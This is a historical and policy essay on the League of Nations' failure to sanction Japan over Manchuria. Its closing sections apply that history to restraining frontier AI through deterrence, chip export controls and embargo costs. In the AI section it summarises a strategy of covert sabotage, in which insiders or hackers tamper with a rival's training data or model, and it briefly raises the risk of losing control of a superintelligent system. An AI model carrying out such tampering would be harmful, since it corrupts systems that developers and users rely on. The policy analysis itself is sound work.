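A government that wants to act but cannot will normally study its options before giving up, and take whatever small steps it can. The British cabinet turned against coercion months before it received its study of sanctions, which suggests that it did not want to act. But ministers already knew that the navy was weak in East Asia, and may have ruled out coercion for that reason. Simon's refusal even to propose recalling envoys from Tokyo, which Cecil later complained about, is better evidence of unwillingness, because Britain could have taken that step even with a weak navy.

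Ministers' unwillingness to act does not show that they approved of what Japan had done. Austen Chamberlain's speech of 27 February 1933 is an example of disapproval combined with caution. He told the House that his sympathies had been "wholly with Japan" when the trouble began, but that he had since concluded that Japan had broken the Covenant, the Pact of Paris and the Nine-Power Treaty. He was now prepared to see the great powers jointly deny arms to a state that rejected a unanimous League decision. But his view of what Britain should risk had hardly changed. He warmly welcomed the government's promise to keep Britain out of the dispute, and he firmly opposed a British blockade.

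Simon's position was much the same. He accepted that Japan had violated the Covenant, but told the Commons that "in no circumstances" would the government allow Britain to be a party to the struggle. He did not say the government would reconsider if the United States joined in or the Singapore base were ready.

Sympathy with Japan therefore helps to explain why condemnation took seventeen months, but not why no sanctions followed. By then much of the sympathy had gone, though the powers still judged that Manchuria was not worth a serious risk. Some British ministers did value the League itself. Lord Reading wrote in October 1931 that it would be "nothing short of a calamity" if the League found no way round the difficulty. But valuing the League did not settle how much Britain should risk to defend it.

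### Thorne's objection to a single motive

Thorne rejected any single explanation of the policy, including unwillingness to act. Gittings reports that Thorne thought it a crude simplification to explain British conduct largely by ideas of empire, or American conduct by the pursuit of foreign markets. Thorne attributed Western leaders' mistakes about Japan to "a failure of imagination", in that they did not grasp how far politics in Tokyo had changed. Gittings instead blamed "too much imperialism". He criticized Thorne for relying on Western archives, neglecting Chinese writers, and treating all constraints as if they were equally important.

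The last complaint is fair, because a historian who lists a dozen influences on a decision should also indicate which mattered most. But Gittings's own account is inconsistent on the crucial point. He writes that the powers let Japan go so far because they believed it would keep its appetite within bounds. A few lines later he writes that nobody in the West had ever doubted that Japan wanted to take as much Chinese territory as possible. If the first statement is true, Western governments misjudged Japan, which is close to what Thorne says.

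Thorne is also right that the people involved did not share a motive. Sir Alexander Cadogan, the Foreign Office's adviser on League affairs and a colleague of Wellesley's, was closer to Cecil's opinions than many of his superiors were. Amery opposed penalties because he thought Japan had a good case. Chamberlain thought Japan's case was bad but did not want Britain drawn into the fighting, and Lytton expected penalties to make the conflict worse. Persuading one of these three that he was mistaken about Japan would not have answered the objections of the other two.

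## Testing the explanations against one another

Amery, Chamberlain and Lytton disagreed about Japan, but none of them wanted Britain to join a trade embargo. So the fact that the League imposed no sanctions fits every explanation. But the explanations do not apply equally well to the three moments when a League body could have turned to sanctions.

| Explanation | Autumn 1931 | Shanghai, early 1932 | February 1933 |
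|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's vote | Strong: blocked the October deadline | None: no longer counted | None |
| No "resort to war" | Strong: both sides denied a war | Weaker: weeks of open battle | Weakest: Jehol under attack |
| British naval weakness | Probably a background assumption | Strong | Strong |
| American absence | Moderate: Stimson promised not to obstruct, but trade would continue | Strong | Strong: Stimson refused support |
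| The slump | Strong as a distraction | Modest | Modest |
| Chinese weakness | Strong: little resistance | Weak: China fought for five weeks | Strong: Jehol collapsed |
| Unwillingness | Strong: sympathy, and hopes for Shidehara | Strong | Strong, though sympathy had faded |

British naval weakness, American absence and unwillingness come closest to covering all three. This counts in their favour, but one obstacle can also replace another. Japan's veto and the financial crisis may have kept the League from acting in the autumn of 1931. By the time neither mattered much, the Kwantung Army held most of Manchuria and would have been far harder to dislodge.

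### Italy in 1935

When Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, several of the obstacles to sanctions in 1931 remained. The slump was not over, the United States was outside the League, Italy had a permanent seat on the Council, and Ethiopia was even poorer and worse armed than China. Italy attacked without declaring war, as Japan had, and argued that Ethiopia was too disorderly to deserve the Covenant's protection. Yet by 11 October fifty states had agreed that Italy had resorted to war in disregard of the Covenant, according to *League of Nations Sanctions*, an article in a series on Ethiopian history. Only Italy voted against, while Albania, Austria and Hungary, which depended on Italy or sympathised with its government, abstained.

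Fifty-two of the League's fifty-eight members then applied sanctions (Henry Farrell, *The Modern History of Economic Sanctions*, 2022). They stopped selling Italy certain goods and stopped buying from it, so that it would run out of foreign exchange. British and French officials expected the summer rains to hold up the invasion while the Italian economy weakened. But the Italian army, which used chemical weapons, advanced faster than they had expected and entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936.

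No condition that the two cases share can have been enough on its own to prevent sanctions. The comparison also weakens Gittings's argument that Japan escaped sanctions because it was one of the colonial powers. Italy was one too, and it was doing in Africa what Britain and France had done there within living memory.

The conditions shared by the two cases could still have mattered more in Japan's. The United States bought about two-fifths of Japan's exports before silk prices collapsed, so its absence would have left a much larger gap in an embargo on Japan than in the one on Italy. Ethiopia's weakness also had a different effect from China's, because the Ethiopian army was fighting when the League decided.

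There were at least six differences between the cases:

- **The naval balance and distance.** Italy's sea routes to Ethiopia ran through the Mediterranean and the Suez Canal, where Britain had bases and could quickly assemble a stronger fleet than Italy's.
- **Warning.** Italy prepared its invasion openly for months. Bunk notes that the British and French finance ministries had already drawn up detailed plans for economic pressure. The Kwantung Army took Mukden overnight, and the British cabinet received its study of sanctions against Japan more than five months later.
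- **The victim's insistence.** Ethiopia appealed under Article 15 in March 1935, more than six months before the invasion, and pressed for the Covenant to be applied. China never formally invoked Article 16 against Japan in 1931–1933.
- **Public opinion.** In the Peace Ballot, a private referendum that League supporters organised in Britain in 1934–35, about ten million people voted for economic measures against an aggressor. Fewer than seven million supported military measures. The government faced a general election in November 1935.
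- **The memory of Manchuria.** In July 1933 Noel-Baker wrote, in a memorandum that Thorne quotes, that the League had never "sunk to so low an ebb in influence and prestige". Its supporters had strong reason to fear a second failure.
- **Germany.** Hitler had announced German rearmament in March 1935. Members who wanted the League to restrain Germany had more reason to show that the Covenant still counted, although France also wanted Italy as an ally.

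All six factors favoured firmer action in 1935, though Germany also gave France a reason for caution. One comparison therefore cannot show which factor mattered most.

Ministers' expectations about the target differed less between the two crises. Simon told the cabinet in November 1931 that Japan would not obey the League. In the summer of 1935 the American ambassador in Rome wrote that Italy was "irrevocably determined to proceed in Africa" and would meet any opposition with an attack (quoted in Costa, *The Manchurian and Abyssinian Crises and the Failure of Collective Security*). Expecting Italy not to give way evidently did not stop governments from imposing sanctions on it.

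Britain's stronger navy did not end the fear of war either. As Henry Farrell explains, Britain and France would not add harsher measures because Italy might attack their empires. *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) describes an oil embargo as potentially the most effective way to stop the invasion, but they left out oil. Mussolini had made it known that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. Naval superiority seems to have made governments more willing to start with measures they thought fairly safe. They could have looked for similarly mild measures against Japan in 1932 but did not.

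Other League disputes help a little to separate the causes. When Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu in 1923, the League imposed nothing, although the British navy was far stronger than Italy's, so a favourable naval balance was not enough to bring sanctions. China's repeated appeals in 1937 and 1938 produced no common embargo, which suggests that stronger Chinese pressure would not have brought sanctions in 1932. But by 1937 the members had seen their sanctions on Italy fail, which gave them a new reason to avoid sanctions.

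The League had its clearest successes with weaker states. Tocqueville 21's *Economic Sanctions and the Backlash to Liberal Internationalism* points out that the threat or use of economic pressure restrained Yugoslavia and Greece in the 1920s but failed to deter Japan, Italy and Germany. League members were generally more cautious with targets that were better able to retaliate. British naval weakness could explain this pattern, but so could unwillingness, because governments with little at stake will act only when the risk is small.

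Nicholas Mulder, a historian of sanctions at Cornell University, told Bashir (2023), in *The Rise of Sanctions as a Tool of Modern War*, that Britain and France had to act before a wider coalition could form. Once they agreed to act in the autumn of 1935, almost all the other members followed. If he is right, the smaller states' speeches in 1932 had little chance of producing sanctions unless Britain and France changed their position.

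### Would Japan have backed down?

Britain's military advisers and Salter disagreed about how Japan would likely respond to pressure. Salter had good evidence that an embargo could hurt Japan. Even in 1936, after several years of trying to become more self-sufficient, Japan got 72 per cent of its iron ore, 92 per cent of its scrap iron and 90 per cent of its manganese ore from the United States and the British Empire. The National Interest's *In War, the Economic Weapon Is No Silver Bullet* takes these figures from Mulder's work. They show how much damage an embargo could have done, but not how Japan would have responded.

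Japan had given way to great powers before. In 1895 Russia, France and Germany made it return the Liaodong peninsula, which it had just won from China. The three powers had warships nearby and made their demand within days of the peace treaty. By early 1932, in contrast, Japanese troops had been in Mukden for months and the army was building a new state around it. Japan also gave ground during the Manchurian crisis. In November 1931 the General Staff recalled the column advancing on Chinchow, but the army took the city a few weeks later. In 1932 Japan withdrew its divisions from Shanghai, which it had never planned to keep.

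The Kwantung Army showed little interest in opinion at Geneva. Thorne cites as an example its chief of staff's message to the vice minister of war on 4 June 1932. According to a review by Villa (1976), Thorne's book on the crisis portrayed the army as backed by public opinion and determined to keep to its policy whatever the consequences. Villa criticised other parts of the book but accepted its account of events in East Asia as accurate.

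Supporters of sanctions assumed that civilians who were losing money would press their leaders to make peace, as Benjamin Coates explains in the collection of reviews by Schaefer, Coates and colleagues (2022), *Book Forum*. In Tokyo, such people were in physical danger. Ultranationalists murdered Inoue Junnosuke, a former finance minister, in February 1932 and Dan Takuma, the head of the Mitsui business group, in March. After these murders, bankers and industrialists, who had the best reason to warn that Japan could not afford isolation, had a strong incentive to keep quiet.

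But Japanese policy was not yet fixed. Inukai, the prime minister, was reluctant to recognise Manchukuo, and Japan did so only in September 1932, four months after naval officers killed him. An embargo in February might have given him an argument against the army, or it might have let the army call him a tool of foreigners. The evidence about Tokyo does not show which was more likely, though the murders suggest the second.

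Japan could also have stayed in Manchuria without attacking anyone. It would most likely have done this if only League members had imposed an embargo, because it could still have bought American oil and cotton. The British sanctions paper of March 1932 warned both that an embargo would be futile and that it might drive Japan to war. These warnings are hard to reconcile, because an embargo too weak to hurt Japan would have given it little material reason to risk a war with Britain. Japan might have attacked anyway out of anger or to discourage further measures, but the danger would have been greatest if the embargo worked. Gittings, in his review for ChinaFile, found the argument that joint action would only provoke Japan "a shade frivolous", considering how far Japan went anyway. His criticism is fair when applied to recalling ambassadors, but less so when applied to cutting off oil.

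### The embargoes of 1940–41

The United States eventually cut off Japan's trade, in stages. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan. A year later it began to restrict sales of aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal, and in the autumn of 1940, after Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, it banned all exports of scrap iron and steel. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended American oil sales. Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined in. Japan had oil stocks for less than two years. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Malaya, and it later seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

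American experts had disagreed about this danger. Elizabeth Schumpeter, an economist who studied East Asia, thought that if Japan had to choose between complete submission and "a final desperate attack in the South Seas", the militarists would probably attack. Stanley Hornbeck of the State Department objected to her view, as The National Interest recounts. In 1941 he observed that Japan had "not, in the presence of severe economic pressures, exploded or gone berserk" (quoted by Coates in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues).

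Hornbeck's observation was true of the partial restrictions. They did not stop Japan's expansion, but for about a year they did not lead to war with the United States. Schumpeter was right about what happened once Japan could no longer buy oil. This suggests that an embargo on arms or a few materials in 1932 would have been less dangerous than British planners feared and less effective than Cecil's allies hoped.

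In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Mulder said that American officials had been encouraged by their success with Spain in the summer of 1940, when the threat of losing oil helped keep Franco out of the war. They expected similar pressure to work on Japan, but it strengthened the hardliners in Tokyo, who argued that Japan could be safe only if it controlled its own supplies. Mulder also said that historians disagree about Roosevelt's aims. Some think he wanted to push Japan towards peace, while Marc Trachtenberg has argued that he wanted to roll back Japan's conquests. Roosevelt's aims affect how much we can infer about 1932 from 1941. By November 1941 the United States was asking Japan to withdraw from China as well as Indochina, and Japan might have accepted a smaller demand under the same pressure.

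Japan's position had also changed a great deal between 1932 and 1941. It had been fighting a full-scale war in China for four years, and withdrawing would have meant admitting that its losses had been for nothing. Germany had conquered France and the Netherlands and was at war with Britain, so the European colonies in South-East Asia were badly exposed. Japan had signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union in April 1941, and the German invasion in June made a Soviet attack still less likely. The naval treaties had lapsed, and Japan had expanded its fleet. In 1932 Japan would have faced Britain, France and the Netherlands while they were at peace in Europe, with its own fleet still limited by treaty and the Soviet army on its flank.

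These differences made war a worse gamble for Japan in 1932 than in 1941. But Japan might still have fought in 1932, because British territory in the region was poorly defended and the Japanese army cared at least as much about Manchuria as it later did about southern Indochina. The events of 1941 show that the British fear of war was reasonable, but we can't infer from them how likely war was in 1932.

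Villa drew the opposite lesson from Pearl Harbor. He thought Japan's gamble could be explained only if its leaders had seen American timidity over Manchuria and expected the same again. Past American caution may have encouraged them, but it isn't needed to explain the attack. Japan was running out of oil, which gave it a pressing reason to fight in 1941 regardless of how Stimson had responded over Manchuria.

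*The Economic Weapon*, the dissertation behind Mulder's 2022 book of the same title, argues that fear of sanctions also made aggression more likely, because it encouraged Germany, Italy and Japan to seek self-sufficiency, partly through conquest. A threat of sanctions in 1932 could therefore have made the Japanese army more eager to secure Manchuria's coal and iron, though the army was already taking them without one.

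### Removing one condition at a time

If Britain had finished the Singapore base by 1931, the main fleet would still have needed weeks to arrive, and Hong Kong would still have been exposed. But Japan would have taken a much greater risk by attacking, and the Chiefs of Staff would have written a less gloomy report. Ministers probably still would not have chosen sanctions, because American trade would have kept Japan supplied. A thesis, *Sir John Simon and British diplomacy during the Sino-Japanese crisis, 1931-1933*, concludes that Simon wanted to placate Japan, avoid British isolation and block sanctions, and that British weakness left him no choice. If so, a stronger navy might have made him bolder, but weakness does not explain why he refused to propose recalling ambassadors.

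American membership of the League would have changed little if Hoover had still been president. Hugh Wilson later wrote that membership would have made his country recoil "even farther from the obligations of the Covenant", and Thorne agreed. A president who wanted an embargo would have helped more from outside the League than Hoover would have from inside it, though he would still have needed Congress to pass a law.

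The slump's effect is harder to isolate, because the slump also changed Japan. Mulder told the Hoover Institution that the Depression gave Japan, Italy and Germany the opening they had been looking for. In a prosperous Japan, the army might have had less public support and the cabinet more control over it, so the seizure might have failed or never happened. If it had gone ahead, other governments would have been less distracted and better able to bear lost trade. But the fear of lost markets and the delays at Singapore both began before the slump.

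Taking away Japan's Council seat would have made almost no difference, because a state in dispute could vote under Article 11 anyway. If the Covenant's voting rule had changed too, the October 1931 resolution would have passed, and Japan would have broken a binding deadline on 16 November. The British cabinet, which had turned against coercion five days earlier, would have found it harder to say that the dispute was still open, but it would still have had to choose sanctions. *League of Nations Sanctions* (Doxey, 1987) finds that members had debated and reinterpreted the sanctions procedure for years because they disliked committing themselves in advance. An earlier breach would not have removed this reluctance.

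A united China might have changed the outcome most. The Kwantung Army was small, and a Chinese government able to send large, loyal forces to Manchuria might have deterred the attack or defeated it. If Japan had sent reinforcements, the resulting open war would have been difficult to keep outside Article 16. The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in 1944 that China's failure to resist was "a significant and conclusive reason" why nobody stopped Japan. During the crisis he had seen a wider problem, calling the Manchurian issue "beyond the resources of our civilisation". Thorne quotes both judgements. Events support the earlier one better, because China fought at Shanghai in 1932 and across much of the country from 1937, and the League did not impose sanctions in either war.

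Probably none of these changes would have produced an effective embargo by itself. American participation and British security in East Asia had to change together. If the Americans had joined an embargo while Britain remained weak, it would have hurt Japan badly and given Japan a motive to attack poorly defended British territory. If Britain had finished its base but the Americans had not joined, Britain would have been safer, but Japan would have kept its most important market and supplier. American warships could have provided some of the missing security, but only if Washington had accepted the risk of war as well as the loss of trade.

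The legal conditions also depended on each other. A Chinese request under Article 16 would have achieved little unless Britain or France was ready to say that Japan had resorted to war. Both had an easy excuse not to say so as long as China kept up diplomatic relations with Japan and did not say that the two countries were at war. Eugene Chen's plan of January 1932 would have dealt with only China's part of this problem.

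Britain and France needed only to change their minds to take smaller measures. They could have recalled their ambassadors without an American embargo, a naval base or a ruling on Article 16. They could also have banned arms sales to Japan alone, though this carried the risk of a clash at sea that Simon feared.

### What historians have concluded

People who had worked for the League tended to see Manchuria as an opportunity that governments wasted. Thorne names Cecil and Frank Walters, a former deputy secretary-general of the League who wrote its history, among those who treated the crisis as crucial for collective security. Noel-Baker reported that Arthur Henderson, the Labour foreign secretary until August 1931, often said he could have used the League to get the Japanese out of Manchuria. Their case is stronger on the neglected smaller measures and the long delays than on what the League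 would have done if Japan had held its ground.

E. H. Carr, a former British diplomat, argued in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) that the League's supporters had relied on law and public opinion and neglected power. His argument explains why condemnation did not stop the Kwantung Army, but not why the same governments later imposed sanctions on Italy through the League.

Bassett was more interested in what people in Britain believed during the crisis. The publisher's chapter list for his book includes "The Sanctions Legend" and "'Collective Action' by Great Britain". The second title points to a difficulty with the critics' case, because collective action in East Asia would have depended heavily on the British navy. His evidence about public debate is useful, but a lack of public demand for sanctions does not show that ministers could not have won support for them.

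Thorne's *The Limits of Foreign Policy* (1972) remains the fullest study of British decisions. According to Villa, it defended British policy as "the best that could be maintained under the circumstances" and showed that Britain and the United States reinforced each other's hesitation. Villa thought Thorne had dismissed the wider consequences too easily. He argued that clear action against Japan would have warned Mussolini that he would lose British and French support if he attacked Ethiopia. This is plausible, but only if the action had succeeded. An embargo that collapsed in 1932 could have encouraged Mussolini more than having no embargo did.

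Zara Steiner's *The Lights That Failed* (2005) places the Manchurian crisis in the "hinge years" of 1929–1933, alongside the slump and the failing disarmament talks. These other problems help explain why governments had little attention or money to spare. In this context, Manchuria also looks less like the single moment when the League could have been saved.

According to Coates's summary in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, Mulder argues that sanctions failed in the 1930s because they were so strong that governments found them difficult to use, not because they were a "paper tiger". Coates warns that this comes close to claiming that sanctions would work if only governments fully tried them. For Manchuria, Mulder's argument fits the British fear that a successful embargo would lead to war. It fits less well with the advisory committee's prediction that an embargo would leak badly,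 and it does not explain why governments did not recall their ambassadors.

Maiolo and Robson (2025) argue in *The League of Nations* that the League's overriding purpose was to secure its leading powers' control over the world's resources, weapons and populations. Some British conduct fits this view. For example, Britain responded to Stimson's note of January 1932 with concern for open trade in Manchuria. But a League built only to protect imperial control would have had little reason to condemn Japan for violating Chinese sovereignty a year later.

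*Peace or sovereignty?* (Myrup 2026), a blog post from a University of Copenhagen research project, compares how Japan and China read the Covenant. In August 1932 Japan's foreign minister, Uchida Yasuya, told parliament that Japan's action was "essentially identical" to what other powers had done in similar circumstances. China's foreign minister, Lo Wen-kan, replied that Japan had defied the League, its treaties and world opinion. Myrup concludes that each side could find support in the Covenant because it had to accommodate both empires and the promise of equal sovereignty. She also draws on a 2026 chapter by Tomoko Akami about the "disappearing" Permanent Court of International Justice. Under Article 14, the Council or the Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion. A ruling that Japan had resorted to war would have deprived the governments of one legal argument, but they would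 still have had to decide whether to enforce it.

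## Military reach, economic cost and absent powers in restraining frontier AI

If a group of states agreed to stop training AI systems beyond a certain level of capability, and a great power on another continent went ahead anyway, the group might face three difficulties that the League's members faced over Manchuria. Using force against Japan was dangerous, an embargo would have reduced their own trade, and the power whose help they most needed had not joined the League.

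None of the AI policy works cited below argues from Manchuria, so the comparisons with 1931–33 are this report's own inferences from the history. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) points to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other signatories knew about but lacked the will to punish. *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (Leicht) argues that the Washington naval treaty of 1922 became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race. Other works draw on the history of nuclear weapons.

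### Force against a nuclear-armed state

In 1932 British ministers feared for Hong Kong, Singapore and the empire's shipping, but London was far beyond the reach of Japanese forces. A government that bombed data centres in the United States, China or Russia would be attacking a state whose nuclear missiles could destroy the attacker's cities within about half an hour. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation would outweigh most reasons for attacking. The state under attack might also misread the strike, since a missile heading for a data centre looks much like one heading for a command post.

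Britain could have reduced the danger it faced from Japan by spending more on its fleet and the Singapore base, but no comparable spending would make it safe to bomb a nuclear power.

Governments have used force to stop dangerous technology, but against weaker states. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an essay on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), but Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. The League was likewise readier to threaten Yugoslavia and Lithuania than Japan.

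### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think threats could restrain a great power without open war, and even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI work at Meta.

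They begin with the position of a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival lost control of the system, every country would be in danger. If it kept control, it could dominate the others. Either way, the other states would have a strong reason to stop the project, and they could choose from a ladder of measures:

1. spying on the developers and their facilities;
2. covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the model so that it turns out badly;
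3. open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply;
4. physical attacks on data centres, which the three think would probably be unnecessary;
5. wider hostilities, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The builder could not easily protect itself. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and the centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. If every government understood this, none would expect a bid for superintelligence to succeed, which might produce a standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections. They have little faith in a voluntary pause: "Without the threat of force, treaties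 will be reneged".

Covert sabotage would avoid much of what held Britain back in 1932, because one capable state could carry it out alone, without a base within reach of the target or help from other countries' customs officers. The argument also depends on governments seeing their own survival at stake, which the League's leading members never did over Manchuria.

Critics doubt that the standoff would stop short of open force. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race would speed them up. But it warns of military escalation and expects AI-driven surveillance to make covert sabotage harder. If developers also learned to keep hackers out, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and each side would have to judge whether the other's threat was serious. Governments would then once again face the dangers of bombing a nuclear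 power.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a regime of threatened sabotage may arise by default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and disrupt it. A state with poor intelligence might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The paper's historical examples are Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. The last two give the idea only modest support, because Iran went on enriching uranium after the attacks and North Korea went on building bombs. Sabotage can delay a project, but mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires a government to believe that rivals will stop its project every time it tries.

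MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in a way that favours the builder. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state practising MAIM has to take the first hostile step, relying on its own estimate of what a training run will produce. Ministers who were unwilling to recall their ambassadors from Tokyo in 1932 would have found that hard, and their successors might too.

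### Chips instead of a fleet

Economic pressure looks much more promising than it did in 1932. Japan bought goods that traders in many countries could supply. Frontier AI depends on compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run it. Very few firms can supply the best chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government can therefore obstruct a distant AI developer by refusing an export licence, without using its navy to intercept cargo.

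The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022 through export controls, which require sellers to obtain a licence. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a foreign manufacturer cannot simply take over the sales American firms give up. Britain had no such power over foreign suppliers when it tried an arms embargo in 1933.

But the controls left a large gap. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's chips could rent them in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

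Under the rule described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, while the largest training clusters contain hundreds of thousands of chips. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

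The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts many American-owned operators. British planners in the 1920s similarly worried that cargo could reach Japan through neutral ports.

### How well the controls work

Smugglers still get chips into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled there (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to others. He also insisted that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). His admission is somewhat credible because it was against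 his company's interest, but he did not say how much smuggling was taking place.

Senators at the hearing were as concerned about rented computing power as about smuggling. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). False paperwork can also defeat the controls. Dodge and Hochberg cite a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled the server makers Dell and Supermicro about where machines with restricted Nvidia chips would end up.

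Chinese developers nevertheless expect the November rule to slow them down. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, thinks that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but one source said the rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

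These are forecasts, and the companies may gain from exaggerating the harm if they want the rule relaxed. Chips are also only part of the problem. American companies have become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and a source told The Business Times that this had already helped delay Z.AI. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure from both the US government and American AI companies. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the chip rule contributed.

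The gap between models that anyone can download and the best closed models on public sale was small when the rule came in. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it by counting the days since a closed model first matched each downloadable model's test score. On 3 December 2026 the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released it on 4 November. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind at its release.

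By this measure, Chinese developers are still no more than a few months behind the frontier after four years of export controls. But the measure is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. It leaves out unreleased models, and test scores don't show how many copies of a model a country can run, which also depends on its stock of chips. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using other tests, puts the gap between open and closed models at about four months. These figures also don't show where Chinese developers would be without the controls, and they might be level.

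All these measurements concern models trained before the November rule. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind. A delay of that size would matter greatly to the United States in a race, and might give an alliance time to negotiate. But it would not enforce a ban, because the builder would still reach the forbidden level later.

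The pressure may also weaken with time. Dodge and Hochberg estimate that the West's hold on the key technologies will last five to ten years, though they disclose that an AI model largely wrote that part of their article. Even as a guess, the figure is plausible, because China has a strong incentive to develop its own chips and machines while it cannot rely on foreign ones. Fear of an embargo had a similar effect on Japan in the 1930s.

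In Japan's case it also encouraged conquest, but Taiwan's chip factories are only partly comparable to the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. An oilfield can keep producing under a new owner once engineers have repaired it, while a chip factory needs a constant supply of foreign parts, software and expertise. An invader could deny Taiwan's chips to everyone else more easily than it could use the factories itself. Still, a China that already had no access to those chips would have less to lose from a war that stopped their production.

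### The cost of enforcing a limit

Withholding chips would mean giving up sales, as an embargo on Japan would have for League members. Nvidia earned about $17 billion from customers in China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue. That April the American government began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion as a result. Nvidia still grew, because buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. Cotton growers and oil companies had no such alternative customers in 1932.

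Commercial interests have still influenced the policy. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and American partners and allies protested, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing a year later that Huang had spent years boosting his company's profits at the expense of national security, and asked why the government had let him.

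Third countries bear some of the cost. By late November 2026, data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, though other causes may have contributed. League members promised in Article 16 to share such losses, but the American rule has no similar provision for data-centre owners in countries such as Malaysia.

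All this is small compared with the cost of obeying a limit oneself. League members that punished Japan would have given up only trade. States that enforced a limit on frontier AI would presumably have to observe it too, and AI has become a large part of the US economy. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took.

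The loss to the wider economy would probably be much smaller than those figures suggest. Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6 per cent. If both went into reverse, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which he considers far short of a recession. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effects on productivity and employment have so far been small.

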